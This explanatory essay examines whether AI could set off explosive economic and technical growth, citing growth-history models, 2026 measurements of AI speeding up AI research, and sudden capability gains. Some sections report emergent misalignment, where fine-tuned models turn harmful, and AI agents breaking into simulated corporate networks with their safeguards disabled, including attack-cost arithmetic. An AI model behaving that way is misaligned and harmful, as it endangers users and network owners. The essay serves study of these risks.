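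The fall in birth rates broke the loop, since extra output no longer led to extra people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this change can explain both why growth in world output sped up over the last 10,000 years and why output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that when ideas get harder to find, the number of researchers has to grow exponentially just to keep technology growing at a steady rate. Growth can accelerate only if extra output also produces extra researchers.

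AI could restore the broken link, because a company can turn extra money into extra AI researchers without waiting for children to grow up. The historical record is therefore relevant to AI, provided it shows this kind of loop.

### A few growth modes, or one long curve

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, proposed instead that the world economy grows at one steady exponential rate for a very long time, then moves to a much faster one. Hanson first fitted the sum of four exponential curves to estimates of total world output over two million years. The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, the kind of curve von Foerster's team had used.

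One of the four curves, with a doubling time of 58 years, did not correspond to anything obvious in history. Hanson therefore preferred a version with three modes and a formula that allows each transition to be sharp or gradual:

| Mode | Time for output to double | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

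The estimated change from hunting to farming was sharp, perhaps because hunters and farmers competed for the same land. The change from farming to industry was gradual, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools to farms.

Farming doubled output about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. If another mode sped up growth by a similar factor, output would double every nine to 16 days. The final version of the paper, from December 2000, says that the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century. Hanson was right to be cautious, because the forecast rests on three earlier jumps, and the first, from the growth of animal brains to hunting, does not start from economic growth.

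The better fit of Hanson's models is not decisive either. They have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three, and a more flexible curve will nearly always fit better. Growth since 2000 also provides a test of the preferred model. Its formula implies that output doubles about every 12.5 years at the point where industry overtakes farming, but in Roodman's figures the world economy took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

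Roodman returned to a single accelerating curve but added chance. In this model, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but random shocks such as plagues and inventions can change the economy's path for a long time. Roodman fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and ran it thousands of times from the same starting point. The economy exploded by 3000 BC in one run and still had not exploded by AD 5000 in some others. Actual history stayed close to the middle of the simulated range.

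Starting from 2019, the model's median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The estimated chance that no explosion would ever happen was one in 10^69. That is far too confident for a claim about the economy, because the calculation allows for errors in the model's numbers but assumes the form of its equation is right. Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the equation must fail somewhere. One reason it would fail is that new technology takes time to spread. Roodman notes that such delays prevent infinite output, and Ord develops this point.

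Roodman then checked whether the great economic revolutions were just large random shocks on a smooth curve. When fitted only to data up to 1700, the model put actual output in 1820 at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even when the model was fitted to data that included the earlier surprises. Three such results in a row are hard to attribute to chance, so the Industrial Revolution looks like a break with what came before, even in a model built on continuous acceleration. Since 1990, however, growth has repeatedly been lower than the model predicted.

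### How good are the early numbers?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the sources of the figures. Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single transition fits the evidence at least as well.

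The agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share data. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces some of the connections. The economist Brad De Long based his series for world output on Kremer's population figures, and Hanson used De Long's series. For the period before 1500, Angus Maddison, another standard source, relied heavily on the same 1978 population atlas as Kremer.

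Whether Kremer's table shows growth accelerating after the year 1 depends on its population estimate for that year. The table has the population rising from 170 million in the year 1 to 425 million in 1500. Had it grown at that rate for the previous 10,000 years as well, only about 380,000 people would have been alive in 10,000 BC. The table gives four million, so growth must have been slower before the year 1 than after it. But if the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, growth was faster before that year than after it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who disagreed with much of Garfinkel's analysis, accepted that an error of this size was quite possible.

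Garfinkel also doubts that one mechanism could have driven growth throughout history. Human evolution may have mattered most for hunter-gatherers, while clearing land and breeding better crops may have mattered most for farmers. Organised research played almost no part until recently. The surge in population after 1500 was partly due to a one-off event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

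Christiano replied that explaining growth with several separate modes requires more assumptions than explaining it with a single noisy acceleration, and that historians' sense of distinct "revolutions" may be no more reliable than the early population figures. The better data from after 1500 show growth speeding up over several centuries rather than in one jump. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few hundred years would look the same.

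In a reply to Garfinkel, Roodman agreed that the accelerations may best be seen as separate episodes, but denied that this makes another acceleration less likely. If Hanson's modes continued, each would last for a similar number of doublings, and each doubling would take less than a hundredth as long as in the previous mode. The total length of all the modes would therefore be finite, and the sequence would end in a singularity, like Solomonoff's. Ord's objection also applies here, because an economy that doubled every few seconds would have to build factories faster than the materials for them could be delivered.

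Total growth can also jump without a sudden change in any part of the economy. Christiano pointed out that this can happen when a small, fast-growing part becomes a large one. Suppose that 1% of an economy doubles every year while the rest stands still. Total growth is 1% in the first year, 4% in the third and 56% in the eighth, although neither part's growth rate has changed. Hanson's first model, a sum of exponential curves, likewise produces what look like distinct regimes without any threshold. Anyone who had measured the small part separately could have seen the change coming.

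The historical record therefore establishes only one large rise in the growth rate, around the Industrial Revolution. The evidence for a series of regime changes, or for a single acceleration going back to the Stone Age, is inconclusive. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* is a little more favourable to the long acceleration, calling the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit. World growth probably also rose with the transition to farming, but the data are too poor to show how abruptly.

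The last half-century fits neither pattern well. *Hyperbolic growth* argues that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate has fallen from about 6% to 3.5% a year, and that growth seems never to have slowed over so many doublings before. This slowdown may mean that the fastest growth is already in the past. But if Kremer and Davidson are right about the cause, it shows only what happens when more output stops producing more researchers.

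## What measurements of AI progress show so far

Progress in AI adds more researchers, in the form of AI systems, but this feedback loop may still be too weak to sustain itself. Since September 2026, economists, evaluators and AI companies have published several measurements relevant to its strength.

### Following one gain around the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt at measurement. It follows a gain in AI through three steps: better algorithms make a more capable model, the model makes research more productive, and the research produces better algorithms. Each step has a number for how strongly it responds to the one before. If the product of the three numbers is greater than 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining, so the product is a reproduction number, R.

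The return to research, or λ/β, is how fast algorithms improve divided by how fast research effort grows. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so a given result needs a third of the computing it needed the year before. Companies' staff and chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

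The remaining number is how much one point on the index raises research productivity. The product exceeds 1 if this number is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points, which makes research 1% more productive and eventually improves algorithms by another 1%. Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

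Reported gains are smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which gives an R of about 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for the 9%. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, made about a different model, and is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even an engineer who writes code four times as fast may have to wait for chips to test it.

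The return to research is also uncertain. The estimate that algorithms triple in efficiency each year dates from 2024, and a newer one says tenfold. If research effort still triples each year, the choice between these estimates can decide which side of the threshold R is on:

| Yearly gain in algorithms | Productivity gain over 16 points | R |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 0.3 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 0.6 |
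| 10 times | 2 times | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.2 |

The last two rows probably overstate R, because research effort may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 6.5 could also be wrong. It is based on how scores rise with computing, on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips. Some recent algorithms bring their full benefit only in very large training runs, so they might add much less if the supply of chips stopped growing.

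Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger. Their 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than the earlier ones did. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

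### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR researchers then spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's data on staff, computing and unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to passages from the assessment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

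The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it does not cover every choice that METR had to make. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast.

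METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Staff said that AI mostly assists them and makes few contributions on its own. In informal polls in October, some staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. That speedup would be enough to cross the threshold in the 16-point calculation, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount. The latest models also score higher than Opus 4.8, so the gain would be spread over more than 16 points.

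Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

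A doubling of pace does not show that Anthropic is above the threshold, because a company with an R of 0.5 would eventually double its pace too. A company just above the threshold could show the same doubling in its first year. The two companies would differ only later, or if the supply of chips and staff stopped growing.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a series of notes that began in 2024 and was still running when METR published, offers a rival explanation that needs very little feedback. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Nobody credited AI assistance for that speedup, because AI agents were not good enough yet. The rise in Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so perhaps the company was just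 late to the same training method. On this account, each company's rate of improvement doubles once and then stays at the new rate.

### A measure that reasoning training does not affect

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, before it learns to reason or follow instructions. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

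Reasoning training comes after pretraining, so a late start on it could not have caused this drop. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI help. OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company solved its problems, it could apply all the ideas its staff had saved up and use far more chips, so the loss would have dropped steeply even if people had done all the research.

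The slow years in the data fit this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they are almost three years apart. A backlog can be used only once, so if gw is right, the steep fall should end within a model or two. The fall continued with OpenAI's next internal model. Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code was small.

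Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns afterwards, including most of what makes it useful for research. Companies also divide text into pieces differently and test on different samples, so their losses are hard to compare.

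### "Exactly zero instances"

A year earlier, some critics denied that there was any acceleration. El Louadi, in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), found "exactly zero instances" of the process Good had described. A graph in the paper shows AI's "observed" loss falling along a smooth line from 2012 to 2025, with no bend that would suggest self-improvement.

El Louadi calculated that line from the growth of computing, using a formula for how much loss should fall as computing grows, so the line would have looked the same even if AI had doubled the pace of research in 2024. El Louadi also notes that yearly gains on a popular test called MMLU shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose nearly fivefold. But MMLU has a maximum score, so gains must shrink as models approach it.

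Later measurements contradict El Louadi's claim that AI progress had not sped up. On the Epoch index, progress in OpenAI's models had already sped up in 2024, and progress in Anthropic's was speeding up around the time El Louadi was writing. The loss figures followed within months. El Louadi's narrower claim, that no AI system had kept improving itself without people, has held up better. Even in October 2026, Anthropic's staff described AI mainly as an assistant.

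### What agents can do by themselves

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to measure the work AI completes alone. They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and used those times to find the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best systems had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added harder tasks and found horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months.

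A doubling every 3.6 months is very fast growth, but it is not clearly accelerating. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the earlier version of the graph showed a doubling every four months. That difference is small for such a noisy measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the plausible range for one model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

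Success on ordinary research work is lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks unaided. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March. The rates also depended heavily on the kind of work:

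| Kind of work | Tasks completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

If agents succeed on just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks, their horizon on OpenAI's own work is probably about three hours, compared with 27 on METR's tasks. The comparison is rough because the models differ and real work is messier than tests a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks the gap is real and widening. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's graph had implied.

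OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents do the work of ten without them, each is about 1.7 times as productive. That is close to what technical workers told METR and far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported.

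Another test measured progress per dollar. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, covering computing and running costs, to try to improve on a recent record. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The best AI model was cheaper than people only for budgets up to $3,300, and Opus 4.8 gained just 1.5%. Two older models made no real progress.

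The agents found some cheap improvements, then ran out of ideas that were worth the money, as one would expect if AI's contribution to research has steeply falling returns. But the human figure is very uncertain, because it comes mainly from interviews with two contributors. METR published the results in July, before the newest models came out.

### Progress where answers are easy to check

Companies train reasoning models partly by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A fourth measure, on which models had no outside tools, showed none. But it included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

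METR's November tests included work that needs judgement. AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This result is directly relevant to the loop in which AI improves AI, because writing good evaluations is part of AI research. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Cunningham and colleagues, like Chalmers, consider that AI might improve rapidly at AI research while improving at other tasks, such as running a hospital, only at the old pace. In their model, weak judgement stops the self-improvement loop only if AI research depends on judgement.

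The model also allows for temporary bursts of faster progress. If a company's code runs its chips at half their possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. As in Burtsev's model, progress might cross the threshold while such gains last and then fall back below it. The researchers expect the largest gains in this kind of work, because anyone can time a piece of code, whereas testing a new language model design may require an expensive training run.

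### Feedback or more inputs

Suppose a company gets no help from AI. It triples its staff and chips every year, and with a return to research of 1, its algorithms become three times as efficient every year. If investors then get excited and the company multiplies its staff and chips by nine every year instead, its algorithms will eventually improve ninefold each year, which is two triplings a year instead of one. A graph of its progress would bend upwards much as Anthropic's did, even without feedback from AI. Progress would slow again when investors lost interest.

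With an R above 1, progress would keep speeding up instead. Staff and chips have kept growing at every leading company, so nobody has seen which would happen. Some inputs have even grown faster. In October, the typical OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September.

METR is confident that Anthropic's training runs did not grow any faster than before. Companies also use chips to test ideas, however, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that these account for much of the change. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

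(research labour)^0.55 × (chips for research)^0.45

If AI doubles the work researchers get done and the company also doubles its research chips, progress is twice as fast. If the number of chips stays the same, progress is only 1.46 times as fast. A company has good reason to expand both together, because researchers who produce ideas faster need more chips to test them. When Tadepalli counts the extra chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's figure of 80% to less than half.

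This weakens the case that AI labour alone is driving the change, but the extra chips are partly a result of AI progress too, because better AI brings in money that pays for them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. This loop from better AI to revenue to more chips is the economic feedback in the model by Davidson and colleagues. It is slower than feedback through software. It is also easier to interrupt, because AI companies still depend heavily on investors, whose funding is based on what they expect AI to earn later.

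Keeping a company's staff and chips at the same level for a year would distinguish between the two explanations, but no company has a commercial reason to do it. As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### What researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of these measurements existed. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to move gradually from assisting programmers to developing AI by itself, but they disagreed about what would follow. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those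 at the leading companies, who know more about the newest systems but may also be too impressed by their own work.

These are opinions, and the sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 took part. Field and colleagues found some of these participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", and more through personal recommendations.

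Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research systems for their own or governments' use. Withholding models has already affected the measurements. Anthropic had previously estimated its acceleration at 1.7, and METR got 1.9 partly by including models that Anthropic had not released.

In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Professional-level forecasters gave it 8%. METR's doubling does not prove these forecasts wrong, because it concerns one company and a different measure, but it surprised people who follow the subject closely, including METR's own team. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

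## Sudden gains in what AI systems can do

In July 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. In September its successor scored almost 100%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

People use "jump" for at least three different things. A model's inner workings may reorganise during training, so that it solves problems in a new way. A model may improve smoothly while its scores on a test jump, for instance because the test gives no credit for nearly correct answers. A smooth gain may also have abrupt consequences, as when a program that used to get most of the way into a computer network starts getting all the way in.

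### Reorganisation during training

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, so that it makes fewer mistakes on a set of examples. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps around like a clock face, where 10 + 5 is 3, and held back some of the problems as a test. One network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on the problems it had not seen. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

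Neel Nanda and colleagues later analysed the inner workings of a network of this kind and found that most of the reorganisation behind the jump in its test score was gradual. The network first memorised its training examples. It then gradually developed a general method for addition, which treats numbers as rotations around a circle, while its test score barely moved. The score rose sharply only as the memorised answers faded.

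*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares grokking to a system that tips because of a random shock. Training is noisy because each step uses only a small random batch of examples. In a simplified network, a common penalty on large weights creates separate stable states, and the network stays in a poor one until the noise pushes it over the barrier to a better one. Larger batches are less noisy and so lengthen the expected wait, whose logarithm is proportional to the batch size. Doubling the batch size would therefore turn a wait of 100 steps into one of 10,000. The theory also predicts longer delays in deeper networks.

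Language models also change abruptly during training. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues described *induction heads*, parts of a model that look back for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it then. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", a model with induction heads will predict "Dalloway" when "Mrs" appears again. Induction heads form in a short window early in training, when models also get much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that Olsson's team could control whether and when induction heads formed by changing the model's design, which is better evidence of a real mechanism than a match in timing.

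Grokking and the formation of induction heads each affect one skill. If a model learns thousands of skills abruptly but at different times, its average performance can still rise smoothly, just as the average state of a hundred meadows can change gradually when each tips at a different temperature. These changes therefore make sudden gains in particular abilities more plausible, but they are weak evidence that AI as a whole would improve suddenly.

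### Sudden changes in behaviour

Training can also change how a model behaves. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure computer code started giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Other researchers reported that the change happens within a narrow window of training steps. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch developed ways to detect such changes and found that behaviour shifted well after the adjustments to the model had peaked. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes abrupt transitions of this kind as an established phenomenon.

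Two months later, *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cast doubt on how robust they are. The team trained a language model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Harmful answers to everyday questions rose sharply in the first round and nearly disappeared after 40 examples of safe advice. They stayed rare in the third round, as if the safe advice had permanently changed the model.

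But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the third round did make the model harmful again, so an accidental difference in length had looked like a lasting change of regime. Earlier researchers had taken a sharp internal change as the sign of a phase transition. In this study, that change appeared in the first round but not in later ones, and it did not reliably match changes in behaviour. The study mostly used one model and one kind of advice, so it does not rule out abrupt changes in behaviour.

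The study's way of measuring misalignment could also make a gradual change look sudden. Like earlier studies, it used a second AI model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fitted human values, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30. If scores fell steadily from 60 to 20, the answers would not have counted as misaligned until their scores dropped below 30.

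### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same problem is central to a longer argument about what models can do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing, while models above a certain size did much better. They called these *emergent abilities*. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists some of the examples, including arithmetic with several digits, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Other researchers worried that dangerous abilities might also appear without warning when a company trained a larger model.

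Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will pass 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit it passes 11% of the time, and at 95% it passes 60% of the time. Its accuracy per digit rises steadily, but its test score stays near zero and then climbs sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the jumps tend to vanish on measures that give partial credit, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer.

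Schaeffer's team accepted that some real jumps might exist, and later work has looked for them on smoother measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes during training that appear in several such measures at once, including the length and variety of the words a model produces, which scoring alone would not easily cause. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains some cases but not all, and that the question is still open.

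*Phase-Transitional Scaling* makes the stronger claim that certain abilities go through true phase transitions. It tested 12 abilities and found that an S-shaped curve fitted the results in 47 of 48 comparisons. But a skill that improves smoothly can also produce an S-shaped curve when it is scored against a pass mark, so the good fit doesn't show which explanation is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests a stricter standard, in which researchers check that a claimed jump persists when they change the measure, the test questions and the wording of prompts, and also look for a mechanism inside the model.

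An ability can also appear abruptly and still be predictable. If researchers give small models extra training on a task, the ability appears in weaker models than it otherwise would. Barez and colleagues report that measuring this shift lets researchers predict whether the ability will have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much computing. A company that uses ten times as much computing for its next model would be outside the tested range.

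### When a small gain finishes the job

Schaeffer's argument removes some jumps from the graph without removing them from people's lives. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit answer has no use for nine correct digits. For long tasks the effect is stronger. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the chance of success is the reliability per step multiplied by itself 100 times:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
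|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Real agents can often recover from mistakes, which makes the effect even larger. A system that is 95% reliable at each step completes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 99.5% per step, and it completes the task 61% of the time.

The change still takes time. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% requires mistakes to become about 22 times rarer, however long the task is. If the rate of mistakes halved every four months, that would take about a year and a half.

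The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen small gains in ability allow AI systems to complete a task they had previously failed. One of its tests is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and all 32 in three of ten attempts. A newer version of the same model later succeeded in six of ten.

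AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would beat the network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Its successor GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs.

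Steady improvement in reliability probably does not explain going from never to always in two months, since mistakes would have had to become far rarer in that time. The older model may have been unable to do some of the steps, so it would have failed however reliably it did the others. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

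Tests with more gradual scoring show a large gain, but not a jump from never succeeding to always succeeding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking challenges involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

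Zero Energy was also easier to attack than a real company's network in some ways. It had no security staff to respond, the models ran with their safeguards off, and a setup error let them reach internal systems sooner than AISI had intended.

How reliable an AI system must be depends on its use. A hospital needs it to work nearly every time, but an attacker who can keep trying needs it to work only once. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, 50 independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. At $168 per attempt, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, they would cost $8,400. These figures apply to an unmonitored network, since defenders who spot the early attempts can stop the later ones. Attackers may therefore be able to do harm with AI systems well before those systems are reliable enough for most useful work.

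The day before AISI published its results, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The results show a steep rise in ability. A tipping point in the stricter sense also requires a move to a new regime, such as one in which defenders can no longer keep up. The test cannot show such a move because it included no defenders.

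### One model, two scores

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, the best models scored under 1%, while people could solve every game. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Like Zero Energy, the test seems to have gone from nearly impossible to easy for AI models within months.

Part of that jump came from software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes from one request to the next, while the adapted one also keeps its hidden reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. With less reasoning effort, it scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one.

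A model's abilities can therefore jump without further training if someone finds a better way to run it, so a safety test that uses one setup may badly underestimate what the model can do with another.

Even 62.7% is a large rise from under 1% in five months, and ARC Prize calls it a "step-function change". It also found that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules, so progress on each game may be close to all or nothing. Other models had scores in between, though, with Claude Opus 5 reaching 30% in July and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reaching 72% in September. On the older ARC-AGI-2, where little room for improvement remained, OpenAI's score rose only from 92.5% with GPT-5.6 to 95.0% with GPT-6. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence.

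### Superintelligence as a literal phase transition

Some researchers propose that superintelligence would be a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Chae (2026), in *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields*, describes a mind as a point moving through N-dimensional space. One force holds the point at a fixed distance from the centre, and another keeps it circulating. A direction is "slow" if a push in that direction takes a very long time to fade. Chae counts the system as superintelligent if a substantial share of its directions stay slow as N grows, while the point's distance from the centre remains firmly fixed. In simulations, the share of slow directions passed 99% at moderate values of N.

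The choice of force nearly guarantees this result. The force depends only on the distance from the centre, so it resists movement in one direction and leaves the other N − 1 free. Similarly, a marble in a circular groove rolls back when pushed up the side but not when pushed along the groove. With 100 dimensions, 99% of the directions are free.

The simulated system also performs no tasks, so only the definition connects its slow directions with intelligence. Chae says the simulations do not aim to reproduce any particular biological or artificial system. He also says transformers, the design behind today's language models, do not generally reach the proposed phase. Researchers could test whether slow directions in real networks accompany greater ability, but the paper does not measure this.

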